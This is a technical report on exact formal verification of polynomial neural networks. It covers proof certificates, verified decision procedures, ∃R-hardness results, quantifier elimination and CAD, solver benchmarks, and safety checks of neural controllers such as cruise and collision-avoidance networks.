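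A polynomial network can avoid rounding if its weights and inputs are integers and the program uses wide enough integers. Alternatively, a verifier can model the rounding bit by bit. Philipp's system translates floating-point addition, subtraction and multiplication, the only operations a polynomial network needs, into logical circuits and passes the result to a SAT solver. A proof assistant has checked that the circuits are correct. The system supports only the usual rounding mode, to the nearest number, and Philipp applied it to program verification, not to neural networks.

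### Why "no counterexample" is hard to check

Checking a counterexample takes one substitution, but a report that there are none is much harder to check. Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues (2020), in *New Opportunities for the Formal Proof of Computational Real Geometry?*, illustrate this with two discs that don't overlap:

$$x^2+y^2<1,\qquad (x-4)^2+y^2<1.$$

A CAD cuts the $x$-axis at $-1$, $1$, $2$, $3$ and $5$ and produces 27 cells. Confirming that no sample point lies in both discs is easy, but proving that the signs at each sample point hold throughout its cell is difficult, because the proof depends on the theory behind the projection, which differs between versions of CAD. The covering method gives a much simpler argument. Points in one disc have $x<1$ and points in the other have $x>3$, so no point is in both.

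For some properties, a single identity is enough. On the test strip,

$$B=3\left(x_2-\tfrac{x_1+1}{3}\right)^2+\tfrac{25}{3}\left(x_1+\tfrac7{10}\right)\left(-\tfrac1{10}-x_1\right)+\tfrac14.$$

The square is never negative, and both factors in the middle term are nonnegative on the strip, so $B\ge\tfrac14$. We only need to expand the right-hand side to check this proof, so it doesn't matter how anyone found the identity or whether their software was reliable.

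### Procedures verified in proof assistants

In principle, someone could verify a decision procedure once and then trust all its answers. Proof assistants such as Rocq, Isabelle and Lean make this possible, because a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. *Formal proofs in real algebraic geometry* (Cyril Cohen and Assia Mahboubi, 2012) describes a complete quantifier elimination procedure verified in Coq, as Rocq was then called. The procedure's running time is bounded only by a tower of exponentials whose height depends on the number of quantifiers.

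The first complete procedure in Isabelle came ten years later, in Kosaian, Tan and Platzer's *A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL* (2022). Their method combines Tarski's approach with a later one and needed about 8,500 lines. It considers every combination of signs for the leading coefficients, including impossible ones such as $y^2<0$. They regard it mainly as a theoretical contribution and a step towards faster verified methods.

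Verifying CAD itself is much harder. Kosaian and colleagues report that by 2022 only the one-variable case had been fully verified, once in Isabelle and once in PVS, another proof assistant. Mahboubi had implemented the general algorithm in Coq but had not yet proved it correct. In Lean, *Formalizing Wu-Ritt Method in Lean 4* (2026) verifies a method for breaking up systems of polynomial equations. This work could support later work on real geometry, but it has not yet produced an executable program, and the method handles equations but not inequalities.

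### Proofs for individual answers

We can have the solver produce a proof of each answer and check that proof with a small verified program, instead of verifying the solver itself. SAT solvers already work this way, but Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues think a comparable checker for polynomial inequalities is still some way off (*Proving UNSAT in QF NRA*).

Several projects have made partial progress. Kremer, Ábrahám and colleagues (2021) report that the covering method simplifies proof generation in cvc5. *LEAN-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds cvc5's proofs in Lean and supports about 200 of cvc5's 662 proof rules. One of these rules compares a product with its tangent plane: $xy\le bx+ay-ab$ exactly when $(x-a)(y-b)\le0$. When LEAN-SMT can't rebuild a step, it leaves that step for the user to prove. *Formalization of a Proof Calculus for Incremental Linearization*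 covers the rules that cvc5 uses to approximate nonlinear functions by linear ones, a technique that is often effective but incomplete.

Philipp's version of z3 also writes proofs, and verified checkers accepted the proofs for 3,710 of 3,726 queries from program verification. The other 16 went through the bit-by-bit method. For nonlinear arithmetic, the proof format relies on a rule about the signs of products, which is enough for the nonlinear steps in these queries but does not cover the reasoning in NLSAT or CAD.

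The standard version of z3 provides no checkable proof when it reports that a nonlinear problem has no solution. Part of a published argument in quantum foundations relied on such reports to show that certain graphs cannot describe which vectors in a three-dimensional set are perpendicular. *Machine-Checked Certificates for the Geometric Half of the Minimum Kochen-Specker Bound* (Siddique and Mian, 2026) replaces z3's answers for 180 graphs with certificates that use only exact fractions. Each certificate splits the problem into cases by factoring polynomials or writing them as sums of squares, and Lean's kernel checks it in about two seconds or less. Some of these graphs require sums of squares because their equations have complex solutions, so the proof must use properties specific to the real numbers.

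Certificates can also handle more variables than the general exact algorithms can. Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* that a polynomial of degree 11 in eleven variables is nonnegative whenever all the variables are positive. They found approximate sums of squares by numerical optimisation, rounded the coefficients to fractions and corrected them until the identities held exactly. The proof uses 606 matrices and more than 40,000 comparisons of coefficients. Lean runs the largest calculations as compiled code, so the proof depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

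The proof reduces the problem to two simpler inequalities by using a symmetry of the polynomial, which stays the same when its variables rotate. The polynomial from a trained network usually has no such symmetry, so this success does not mean that eleven inputs are generally manageable. This approach can supply proofs that are easy to check, but it cannot replace a decision procedure, because the property may still be true when the search for a certificate fails.

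## Worst-case hardness and the effect of fixing the number of inputs

A decision procedure must work for every polynomial network, including the hardest. Complexity theory gives evidence that some networks take a long time to verify, and the known hard cases have either many inputs or many layers. If we fix both numbers, exact verification takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs.

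### The class ∃R

The *existential theory of the reals* is the problem of deciding whether a sentence "there exist real numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ such that $F$" is true, where $F$ combines polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients. The complexity class ∃R contains every problem that we can translate into this one in polynomial time. A problem is *∃R-hard* if every problem in ∃R translates into it in polynomial time, and *∃R-complete* if it also belongs to ∃R. Replacing "there exist" with "for all" gives the class ∀R. For polynomial networks, deciding whether a property has a counterexample is in ∃R, and deciding whether it has none is in ∀R.

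Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, place ∃R between two better-known classes:

$$\mathrm{NP}\subseteq\exists\mathbb R\subseteq\mathrm{PSPACE}.$$

NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. It lies inside ∃R because real variables can stand for truth values. For example, "$p$ or not $q$" becomes "$p=1$ or $q=0$". PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and Canny proved in 1988 that ∃R lies inside it.

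Most researchers doubt that NP equals ∃R. One obstacle to proving them equal is that solutions can be very long. For example, the equations $x_0=2$ and $x_i=x_{i-1}^2$ for $i=1,\dots,30$ have exactly one solution, and writing out $x_{30}$ takes more than a billion bits. A counterexample may therefore be too long to write down and check by substitution.

### Encoding equations in a network

*Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2023) proves that *reachability* is ∃R-complete for every non-linear polynomial activation. Given a network with rational weights and linear inequalities on its inputs and outputs, the problem is to decide whether some real input satisfies the input inequalities and produces outputs that satisfy the output inequalities. The theorem also allows units that pass on their value unchanged, but squaring units can do this too, because $x=\tfrac14\left[(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2\right]$.

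Reachability is in ∃R because each unit contributes one polynomial equation. It is ∃R-hard because squares can express products. For example, a network with outputs $o_1=(x+y)^2$ and $o_2=(x-y)^2$ can encode the system $x+y=1$, $xy=1$. Since $o_1-o_2=4xy$, the system becomes the input condition $x+y=1$ and the output condition $o_1-o_2=4$. No real input satisfies both, because substituting $y=1-x$ into $xy=1$ gives $x^2-x+1=0$, which has no real root. For a longer product such as $xyz=1$, we add an input $w$ and require $w=xy$ and $wz=1$. A single squaring layer with enough inputs and outputs can therefore encode any system of polynomial equations. Other activations can also produce squares. For example, $(x+1)^3-x^3=3x^2+3x+1$, and repeated differences reduce any higher power to a quadratic.

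The properties in this report usually concern one output or the difference between two, not a long list of output conditions. A second squaring layer can combine the conditions by adding up squared errors:

$$f=(x+y-1)^2+(xy-1)^2.$$

This output is zero exactly where both equations hold, so $f>0$ for every input exactly when the system has no solution. The same construction works for any system of quadratic equations, so verifying that $f>0$ for every input is ∀R-complete for networks with only two squaring layers.

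Wurm (2024) shows in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that robustness to changes of at most $\varepsilon$ per coordinate is a special case of verification. This special case is no easier. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, describes a restricted version of the existential theory that is still ∃R-complete, in which every variable lies between $\tfrac12$ and 2 and every equation has the form $x+y=z$ or $xy=1$. Let one class's score be the sum of the squared errors in these equations, and let its rival's score be 0. At the input whose coordinates are all $\tfrac54$, none of the equations holds, so the first class wins. The network is robust to changes of up to $\tfrac34$ per coordinate exactly when the equations have no solution.

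For ReLU networks, the 2024 paper proves that deciding this kind of robustness is co-NP-complete, so deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A short certificate lists which units are active, and a linear program checks whether some counterexample activates exactly those units. No comparable certificate is known for squaring networks, so they appear to be harder to verify than ReLU networks in the worst case.

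### Properties that are easier or harder than they look

With a single squaring layer and one output, the shape of the region matters a great deal. Take a graph, give each vertex $i$ an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and give each edge a squaring unit, so that

$$f(x)=\sum_{\text{edges } ij}(x_i-x_j)^2.$$

The function $f$ is convex in each coordinate, so it reaches its maximum over the box at a corner. At a corner, $f$ equals the number of edges between vertices with value 0 and vertices with value 1. The bound $f\le M$ therefore holds exactly when no division of the vertices into two groups cuts more than $M$ edges. Deciding this is the complement of the maximum cut problem, so checking the output bound is co-NP-hard. If the allowed inputs form a Euclidean ball instead, checking the robustness of a network with one squaring layer reduces to solving one equation in one unknown for each rival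 class, even for 784 pixels.

Checking whether two networks compute the same function is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, but Schaefer and colleagues note that a randomised algorithm can do it in polynomial time for polynomial networks. The difference between two polynomial networks is a polynomial, and a nonzero polynomial is zero at only a small fraction of the points in a large enough grid. We can therefore evaluate the difference at a random grid point, modulo a random prime to keep the numbers short, and repeat until the chance of missing a nonzero difference is negligible.

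In the 2026 paper, Wurm also concludes that monotonicity is ∀R-hard for every non-linear polynomial activation. However, the argument uses a network whose output stays between 0 and 1 on all inputs and is constant only if the encoded problem has no solution. A nonconstant polynomial is unbounded, so the argument doesn't apply to polynomial networks. The graph example gives the weaker result that checking monotonicity is co-NP-hard, because the output $t\,(M-f(x))$ is nondecreasing in $t$ exactly when $f\le M$ on the box.

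### Does a tolerance help?

Many of these proofs depend on exact ties, so a small tolerance might make the problem easier. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) classified a version with a tolerance $\delta$. The correct answer is "yes" if some allowed input brings the output within $\delta$ of a target region, and "no" if every allowed input leaves it more than $2\delta$ away. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

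They prove that this problem is NP-complete for networks with at most six units per layer and any of a wide range of activations, including tanh, sigmoid and GELU. The activation must be continuous, non-polynomial and easy to compute, with a nonzero slope somewhere. The hardness proof starts from ReLU networks with four units per layer and replaces each ReLU with a small group of smooth units that closely approximates it.

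Bournez and colleagues give no such theorem for polynomial activations, but the hardness part carries over. Let

$$g(u)=\frac{3u-u^3}{2}.$$

Repeatedly applying $g$ to a number $u$ moves it towards 1 if $0<u<1$ and towards $-1$ if $-1<u<0$. Eight applications take $0.1$ to about $0.998$. Multiplying the result by $u$ gives an approximation to $|u|$, and hence to $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)=\tfrac12(u+|u|)$. The number of applications grows only logarithmically with the required precision, so a squaring network can approximate a ReLU network with the same inputs using polynomially many layers of bounded width. The version with a tolerance is therefore also NP-hard for squaring networks, even with four inputs.

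The proof that the problem belongs to NP does not carry over to polynomial networks. It relies on guessing an input and running the network on it with limited precision, which works only if rounding errors grow slowly enough. Repeated squaring can turn 2 into $2^{2^L}$ after $L$ layers, so the same simulation may need exponentially many bits.

### What the doubly exponential lower bounds rule out

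The lower bounds for quantifier elimination and CAD concern the size of their output. To see how the output can become so large, consider the tent function on the interval from 0 to 1, with $T(x)=2x$ up to $\tfrac12$ and $T(x)=2-2x$ after that. If we apply $T$ repeatedly, $m$ times in all, the graph has $2^m$ straight pieces, and each crosses the height $\tfrac12$ once. Let $\Phi_0(x,y)$ mean $y=T(x)$, and define

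$$\Phi_{k+1}(x,y):\quad \exists z\,\forall a\,\forall b:\ \big((a=x\wedge b=z)\vee(a=z\wedge b=y)\big)\Rightarrow\Phi_k(a,b).$$

Then $\Phi_k(x,y)$ means that $2^k$ applications of $T$ take $x$ to $y$. Each step doubles the number of applications but adds only three variables, because "for all" lets one copy of $\Phi_k$ cover both halves. The formula $\Phi_5(x,\tfrac12)$ has 16 variables and is true at $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) values of $x$. The polynomials in any equivalent quantifier-free formula must have at least that many roots in total.

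The 1988 lower bound of Davenport and Heintz relies on formulas of this kind, with many quantifier alternations. In 2007 Christopher Brown and James Davenport gave a simpler proof that works even with one free variable and only linear polynomials. They also found sets of polynomials for which CAD produces doubly exponentially many cells in every variable order. A full CAD of such polynomials is just as large when every quantifier is "for all", because its cells don't depend on the quantifiers.

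Neither result conflicts with the singly exponential bounds of critical-point methods for properties that must hold for all inputs. If we use only "there exists", describing $m$ applications of $T$ takes $m-1$ intermediate variables, so this construction gives only singly exponentially many points. Schaefer and colleagues note that problems with a fixed number of alternations are still in PSPACE. The question about the operator's dial is one such problem, since it has the form "for all, there exists".

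### Few inputs, many layers

When the number of inputs is fixed, the running time is polynomial in the degree, so problems with few inputs look promising. This helps in practice only if the degree stays modest, the inputs are the only variables, and the constants hidden in the bounds are tolerable.

For $s$ polynomials of degree $d$ in $n$ variables, Basu gives a running-time bound of $(sd)^{2^{O(n)}}$ for CAD, and the bound for critical-point methods is $s^{n+1}d^{O(n)}$. Both bounds are polynomial in $s$ and $d$ when $n$ is fixed. But the degree can be exponential in the size of the network, because $L$ squaring layers give degree $2^L$.

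*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) left open whether reachability for ReLU networks can be solved in polynomial time when the dimension is fixed. Bournez and colleagues show that it cannot, unless P = NP, because the problem is NP-complete for networks with four inputs and four units per layer if the number of layers can grow.

Deciding whether a squaring network's output is positive for every input is hard even when the network has only one input variable. Daniel Perrucci and Juan Sabia published a proof in 2007 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a one-variable polynomial has a real root when the polynomial is given only as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications. A squaring network can carry out any such sequence and then square the result $p$, and $p$ has no real root exactly when $p^2>0$ for every input.

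In the worst case, even finding the predicted class at a single given input is at least as hard as finding the sign of an integer computed from the number 1 by a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications. According to Schaefer and colleagues, the best known upper bound for that problem is a class that researchers expect to be far larger than NP.

If we fix both the number of inputs and the number of layers, the degree is constant and the running time is polynomial in the width of the network and the number of bits in its weights. The table shows the Bézout bound $D=d(d-1)^{n-1}$ for the largest system in the 2026 critical-point algorithm.

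| Squaring layers | Degree | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 324 |
| 3 | 8 | 56 | 392 | 19,208 |
| 5 | 32 | 992 | 30,752 | 29,552,672 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,047,552 | $1.1\times10^9$ | $1.1\times10^{15}$ |

The largest random system that the implementation solved had 8,748 complex solutions. If we take that number as the limit, a network with two inputs can have up to six layers, for which $D=4{,}032$, but a network with five inputs can have only two.

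### Expanding the network or keeping its hidden units

Giving every hidden unit its own variable keeps the degree at 2 but adds variables beyond the inputs. Consider a network with two inputs and ten squaring layers of two units each. Each output expands to a polynomial of degree 1,024 in two variables, with up to 525,825 coefficients. If the weights are 8-bit integers, a coefficient can have more than 16,000 bits, and the whole polynomial can take up about a gigabyte. With a variable for each hidden unit, the network becomes 20 short quadratic equations in 22 variables.

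The second form is infeasible for a CAD that treats these equations like any other polynomials. The cell bound from the section on CAD is about $1.7\times10^{10}$ for one expanded polynomial, but it has about 8.7 million digits for 21 quadratic polynomials in 22 variables. Equational constraints can remove most of this growth, but they also bring back the high degree.

Critical-point methods are less sensitive to the choice. Substituting the last layer into the output leaves 19 quadratic equations in 20 variables, and the bound by Elliott and colleagues is then 9,961,472 critical points. The expanded polynomial has at most 1,047,552 critical points.

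The two forms describe the same regions of input space, because the inputs determine every hidden value. Basu gives a bound on the number of connected pieces that treats the equations separately from the other polynomials. If the solutions of the 20 equations form a two-dimensional surface, and $s$ other polynomials of degree at most 2 divide it, the number of pieces is at most

$$C^{22}(2s)^2\,2^{20}$$

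for some constant $C$. For $s$ expanded polynomials of degree 1,024, the corresponding bound is $C^2(1{,}024\,s)^2$. Since $2^{20}=1{,}024^2$, the two bounds differ only by a factor of 4 and the power of $C$. In general, $L$ layers of $w$ squaring units contribute a factor $2^{wL}$ if we keep the hidden variables and $2^{nL}$ if we expand. These bounds favour expansion when the layers are wider than the input, and hidden variables when they are narrower. Basu asked in 2014 whether some algorithm has a running time that reflects the more refined bound.

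Uncertain weights count as variables too, so a property that allows five inputs and three weights to vary is a problem in eight variables. In the 2026 paper, Wurm considers networks with no nonlinear activation, which can be verified in polynomial time when the weights are fixed. If each weight may vary within a small interval, deciding whether some choice of weights and input leads to a forbidden output is ∃R-complete, because an unknown weight multiplies a value that may itself depend on unknown weights. This holds however narrow the intervals are, as long as their width shrinks only polynomially with the number of weights. The proof requires some weights to appear on two connections, as they do in convolutional networks.

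The constants are harder to judge from theory. Even the 2026 algorithm's estimate of about $D^3$ leaves out polynomial factors, so we need measured running times to see what is practical.

### Why the exponent depends on the number of inputs

A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves it in time $f(n)\,N^c$, where $N$ is the size of the input, $n$ is the parameter, and the exponent $c$ does not depend on $n$. For example, an algorithm can decide in time proportional to $2^kN^2$ whether some $k$ vertices of an $N$-vertex graph touch all its edges. A larger $k$ makes the algorithm slower, but for any fixed $k$, doubling the number of vertices makes it take about four times as long.

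The bounds for polynomial networks are weaker because the degree is raised to a power that depends on $n$. Under the estimate $D^3$, doubling the degree multiplies the running time by about 64 for two inputs and by about 33,000 for five. As of 2024, Schaefer and colleagues knew of no ∃R-complete problem that is fixed-parameter tractable for a natural parameter.

There is good evidence that the dependence on $n$ is unavoidable. Take a graph with vertices $1,\dots,N$, and let $P(x)=(x-1)(x-2)\cdots(x-N)$. Choose a polynomial $Q(x,y)$ of degree at most $N-1$ in each variable that equals 0 at pairs of adjacent vertices and 1 at all other pairs, including those where $x=y$. Now consider

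$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_i P(x_i)^2+\sum_{i<j}Q(x_i,x_j)^2.$$

This polynomial is zero exactly when $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are $n$ different vertices, all adjacent to each other (a *clique*). So the property "$f>0$ for every input" holds exactly when the graph has no clique of size $n$. The polynomial has degree less than $4N$, so a squaring network can compute it with a number of layers proportional to $\log N$.

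A fixed-parameter algorithm for such properties would give one for finding cliques, and most complexity theorists believe that no such algorithm exists. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about the difficulty of satisfying logical formulas, the exponent of $N$ in the running time for finding cliques must grow at least in proportion to $n$. If the hypothesis holds, the exponent $O(n)$ of critical-point methods is therefore the best possible, up to a constant factor.

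## Measured running times as the number of inputs grows

Berthomieu and colleagues timed their 2026 critical-point algorithm against four other programs. Each program ran on one thread of a 3.6 GHz server processor with 1,500 GB of memory, and a run counted as a failure if it produced no result within 25 days.

Three of the five programs return a sample point in every region where a polynomial $f$ is nonzero: CAD (from Maple's RegularChains package), the new algorithm, and the older critical-point method that adds a variable and solves $x_{n+1}f=1$. HypersurfaceRegions also determines which sample points belong to the same region, but it is numerical and can miss a region. The fifth program, an SMT solver like z3 and cvc5, only decides whether $f>0$ has a solution and returns one point if it does.

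### Dense polynomials of degree 4

The first tests used random polynomials of degree 4 that contain every possible monomial, with coefficients of about six bits. The table gives the times in seconds, and a dash means no result after 25 days. The second column gives the number of complex solutions, $4\cdot3^{n-1}$, of the largest system the new algorithm has to solve.

| Inputs $n$ | Solutions | CAD | Older method | New algorithm | HypersurfaceRegions | SMT solver |
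|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 108 | 11,000 | 14 | 3 | 84 | 1 |
| 5 | 324 | — | 500 | 10 | 110 | 1 |
| 6 | 972 | — | 37,000 | 120 | 230 | 40 |
| 7 | 2,916 | — | — | 8,800 | 1,100 | 1 |
| 8 | 8,748 | — | — | 1,800,000 | 7,400 | 1 |
| 9 | 26,244 | — | — | — | 38,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 78,732 | — | — | — | 170,000 | 430 |

With four inputs, CAD took about three hours and returned 20,607 points, while the new algorithm took three seconds and returned 13. Adding a fifth input made CAD at least 196 times slower.

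The older method's running time grew much as its theoretical bound suggests. The bound grows by a factor of 64 with each added input, and the measured times grew by factors of 36 and 74. A further increase by a factor of 64 would bring the time for seven inputs to about 2.4 million seconds, just over the limit.

The new algorithm's time grew by factors of about 3, 12, 73 and 205, whereas its cubic estimate gives a factor of 27 each time. Fixed overheads probably explain the small factors at the start. The large factors at the end show that the estimate is too low for this implementation, which solves its systems with msolve instead of the solver assumed in the theory. From seven inputs to eight, the time grew almost as the fifth power of the number of solutions.

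The run with eight inputs took about 21 days. If adding a ninth input multiplied the time by between 27 and 205, the run would take between 1.5 and 12 years on one thread. Most of this work is msolve's calculations modulo different primes, which could run in parallel. If the work were divided perfectly among 64 threads, eight inputs would take about eight hours, and nine would take between nine days and two months. More hardware might therefore make one more input feasible, but probably not several.

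HypersurfaceRegions was faster than the new algorithm for seven or more inputs. The running time of HypersurfaceRegions grew by a factor of only 4.5 to 7 with each input added beyond the sixth.

### Refuting a false property and proving a true one

The SMT solver usually took a second because random polynomials are easy for it. Far out along the $x_i$ axis, $f$ has the same sign as the coefficient of $x_i^4$. If the signs of these ten coefficients are random, the chance that all of them are negative is less than one in a thousand, so there are almost always large regions where $f>0$. The solver can stop as soon as it finds one point in them.

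For a verifier, this corresponds to refuting the false property "$f\le0$ for every input". The ten-input result does not show how long it takes to prove a true property.

A second set of tests contains 13 polynomials from geometry, computer vision and automated theorem proving, with 4 to 8 variables and degrees from 4 to 18. On seven of them, the SMT solver again took a second. On the four called Kalto1 to Kalto4, it took about 10 to 13 days (850,000 to 1,100,000 seconds). No other program finished any of these four within 25 days.

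The Kalto polynomials come from a 2009 proof by Erich Kaltofen, Zhengfeng Yang and Lihong Zhi, who established a special case of a conjecture about matrices by showing that certain polynomials are never negative. A search for a negative value of these polynomials would find nothing. Berthomieu and colleagues subtracted $2^{-32}$ from each one, which can create negative values, but only in thin regions where the original was almost zero. They don't report whether the solver found a point where the new polynomial is negative or proved that there was none. Either way, it would have had to rule out almost the whole space.

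Refuting a false property and proving a true one are therefore different tasks, and a method that does one quickly may be slow at the other. The new algorithm and a full CAD are exceptions. They do nearly the same work in both cases because they compute all their sample points before testing any signs. It makes sense to run a quick search for counterexamples first, and to start a computation that may take three weeks only if the search finds none.

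No program was best on all 13 polynomials. The new algorithm solved nine, including two on which the SMT solver ran out of memory. CAD solved only three, but took at most four seconds for each, while the new algorithm took between 17 and 340 seconds. The largest system the new algorithm solved had 10,296 solutions and took at most 200,000 seconds, which was at least nine times faster than the random system with 8,748 solutions. The number of solutions is therefore only a rough guide to the running time.

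### Boxes, ties and trained weights

None of these polynomials came from a neural network, and the polynomial computed by a trained network would have longer coefficients. With two squaring layers, each coefficient of degree 4 is a sum of products of seven weights: one from the output layer, two from the second hidden layer and four from the first. With 8-bit weights, such a product can have 56 bits instead of six. The theoretical estimate grows only linearly with the length of the coefficients, so longer coefficients should slow the algorithm down without changing how its running time depends on the number of inputs. Narrow layers may speed it up, since they can reduce the number of critical points.

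The tests also covered the whole space, while most properties concern a box. We can handle a box by applying the new algorithm to each of its faces separately. The timings allow a rough estimate of the total running time if we assume that a face with four or more free inputs takes as long as the table indicates and that any smaller face takes at most three seconds.

| Inputs | Interior of the box | All other faces | Total |
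|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 s | at most 2,100 s | about 37 minutes |
| 7 | 8,800 s | at most 8,400 s | under 5 hours |
| 8 | 1,800,000 s | at most 176,000 s | about 23 days |

A box with eight inputs has 6,560 faces besides its interior, but checking them adds only about 10% to the running time, because faces with fewer free inputs take much less time. The number of classes has a larger effect. With ten classes, the procedure must check nine rival classes, so a box with seven inputs would take up to 43 hours.

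These estimates assume that the surface $f=0$ is smooth on every face, so they don't cover properties that hold with an exact tie.

### Solver competitions

QF_NRA, a category in the annual SMT solver competition SMT-COMP, consists of polynomial equations and inequalities without quantifiers, the form that a search for counterexamples takes. According to SMT-COMP's *QF_NRA (Single Query Track)* (2024), the solver Z3-alpha solved 2,813 of 3,104 problems with a limit of 20 minutes each. It found solutions to 1,418 of them and reported that the other 1,395 have none. The solver cvc5 came second with 2,788, but it reported that no solution exists for more problems (1,428), which is the harder task for a verifier. Neither solver gave a wrong answer.

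Z3-alpha averaged under 19 seconds on the problems it solved, and most of its failures were timeouts. If a similar solver hasn't answered after a few minutes, waiting a little longer may not help much.

Another track requires the solver to print a solution, which the organisers check. SMT-RAT ranked first in that track with 2,090 of 2,777 problems, ahead of cvc5 with 2,017 (SMT-COMP, 2025). In the much smaller category with quantifiers, SMT-RAT and YicesQS each solved 93 of 99 problems, and SMT-RAT took less than five minutes in total for its 93 (SMT-COMP, *NRA (Single Query Track)*, 2024).

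The competition problems vary widely in their number of variables, so these success rates don't establish a limit on the number of inputs. An experiment with a cruise controller shows that the rates also don't apply to neural networks.

### Controllers with two or three inputs

The cruise controller from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) is a ReLU network that sets the acceleration $a$ from the distance $p$ to the car ahead and the relative velocity $v$. The aim is to prove that the car never hits the one in front, however long the trip lasts.

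The VerSAILLE method starts from an existing proof that a general driving strategy is safe. From this proof it derives a property of the network alone, namely that the network always chooses an acceleration the strategy allows. The property only has to hold in states where the car can still stop in time, i.e. where $p>0$ and $2Bp\ge v^2$, with $B$ the strongest possible braking. The network is piecewise linear, but the property contains polynomials.

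A second method, Mosaic, checks the property in three steps.

1. It encloses each polynomial constraint between piecewise linear bounds.
2. An ordinary verifier for ReLU networks looks for violations of the resulting linear constraints.
3. Around each violation there is a region where the network is a single linear function. Mosaic substitutes this function into the original polynomial constraints and asks z3 whether the region contains a real counterexample.

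The last step makes the method complete. Its only variables are the network's inputs (two here), not the 256 hidden units.

Mosaic took 87 seconds to show that the controller was unsafe, with wrong decisions on about 3% of its inputs. After the controller was retrained, Mosaic took 124 seconds to prove it safe except at very small distances. Teuber and colleagues also ran general solvers on both problems, with the whole network written as a formula. Three solvers, including cvc5, had not finished after 12 hours. Z3 and Z3++ returned "unknown", and Mathematica ran out of memory. Z3++ and cvc5 had taken the first two places in the QF_NRA category of SMT-COMP the year before.

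A larger test used eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. There is one network for each previous piece of advice, and each has six layers of 45 ReLU units. Three inputs varied in the test. Mosaic took 17 and 21 minutes to prove two of the networks safe when the other aircraft flies level. For one of the two, the linear bounds alone produced false alarms, so the proof also needed the exact step.

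The other six networks were unsafe. Mosaic took between two minutes and 1.4 hours to find a first counterexample in each, then continued for up to 5.5 hours to list every region that contains one. Listing all such regions can therefore take far longer than finding one counterexample or proving that none exists.

Using the same approach, Mosaic found that a network steering an airship around obstacles could output unsafe actions in large parts of its input space, even though the airship never crashed in 30,000 simulated steps with random wind. These actions lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which random wind rarely produces.

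None of these networks is polynomial. VerSAILLE also covers polynomial activations, but Mosaic requires a piecewise linear network. The methods in this report could replace Mosaic for a small polynomial controller. If the cruise controller had two squaring layers, $a$ would be a polynomial of degree 4 in $p$ and $v$. The constraints include the square of $v+Ta$, where $T$ is the time between decisions, so their degree would be at most 8. Eliminating one of the two variables would leave polynomials of degree at most 64 in the other, which is a small problem for CAD.

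A *barrier certificate* can also prove safety over unlimited time. It is a function whose sign separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. If the system, its controller and the certificate are polynomial, the conditions for a valid certificate are polynomial inequalities in the state variables. In 2024 Teuber and colleagues reported that, for continuous-time systems, researchers had verified such certificates only for simple linear controllers. Those proofs used dReal, a delta-decision procedure.

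### Quantifier elimination for a collision-avoidance network

In *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019) applied quantifier elimination directly to a drone collision-avoidance network with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. They used Redlog, a program that implements virtual substitution and partial CAD, to compute the exact range of each output around a given input.

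The difficulty in this problem comes from the number of *branching* units rather than from degree, since all the polynomials have degree 1. Branching units are active for some of the allowed inputs and inactive for others, and each one adds an "or" to the formula. Redlog solved problems with six to eight branching units within a few tens of seconds, but one more could raise the time above 1,000 seconds.

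The running time depends strongly on the size of the region, because a larger region contains more branching units. Ren and colleagues tested five inputs, using ten threads and a two-hour limit. When each normalised input could change by at most 0.005, four of the five exact computations finished, in 21 to 112 seconds. At 0.01 only one finished in time, and at 0.025 none did. For one input, doubling the permitted change from 0.005 to 0.01 increased the time from 75 to 16,216 seconds.

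Computing approximate ranges scaled better. Ren and colleagues divided the input space into 32 parts, allowed some overestimation, and proved that one output never exceeds 1,500 over a much larger region. This took an average of 82 seconds per part.

Unlike the approximate method, the exact method can also determine how far the inputs may change before an output moves by more than $0.000003$. Ren and colleagues left the size of the input change as a free variable, and Redlog returned the limit, about $0.0046$, in 4.5 seconds. This step was fast because an earlier computation had already identified the few branching units. A polynomial network has no branching units, but its degree grows with each layer.

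### Bernstein bounds before CAD

*PolyARBerNN* (Fatnassi and Shoukry, 2022) tries to settle most of a region with a bound that is quick to compute, and uses CAD only on the rest. The bound comes from the *Bernstein coefficients* of a polynomial on a box. At every point of the box, the polynomial's value is a weighted average of these coefficients, so it lies between the smallest and the largest.

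On the segment of the test strip where $x_2=0$, the running network has $B=-8x_1^2-6x_1$. The Bernstein coefficients there are $0.28$, $1.84$ and $0.52$, so $B$ is at least $0.28$, which is its true minimum on the segment. Interval arithmetic gave only $B\ge-3.32$.

On the whole box with $-1\le x_2\le1$, the smallest of the nine coefficients is $-2.72$, so the bound is inconclusive. If we cut the box at $x_2=0$ and $x_2=\tfrac12$, all 27 coefficients of the three pieces are positive, and the smallest is $0.07$. This proves, without finding any roots, that class $c$ wins everywhere in the box.

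When the coefficients aren't enough to decide a piece, PolyARBerNN bounds the polynomial from above or below by a convex quadratic, or splits the piece again. A small neural network chooses among these steps. A poor choice makes the procedure slower but can't cause a wrong answer. PolyARBerNN passes the small pieces that remain to z3 or Yices, which use methods based on CAD.

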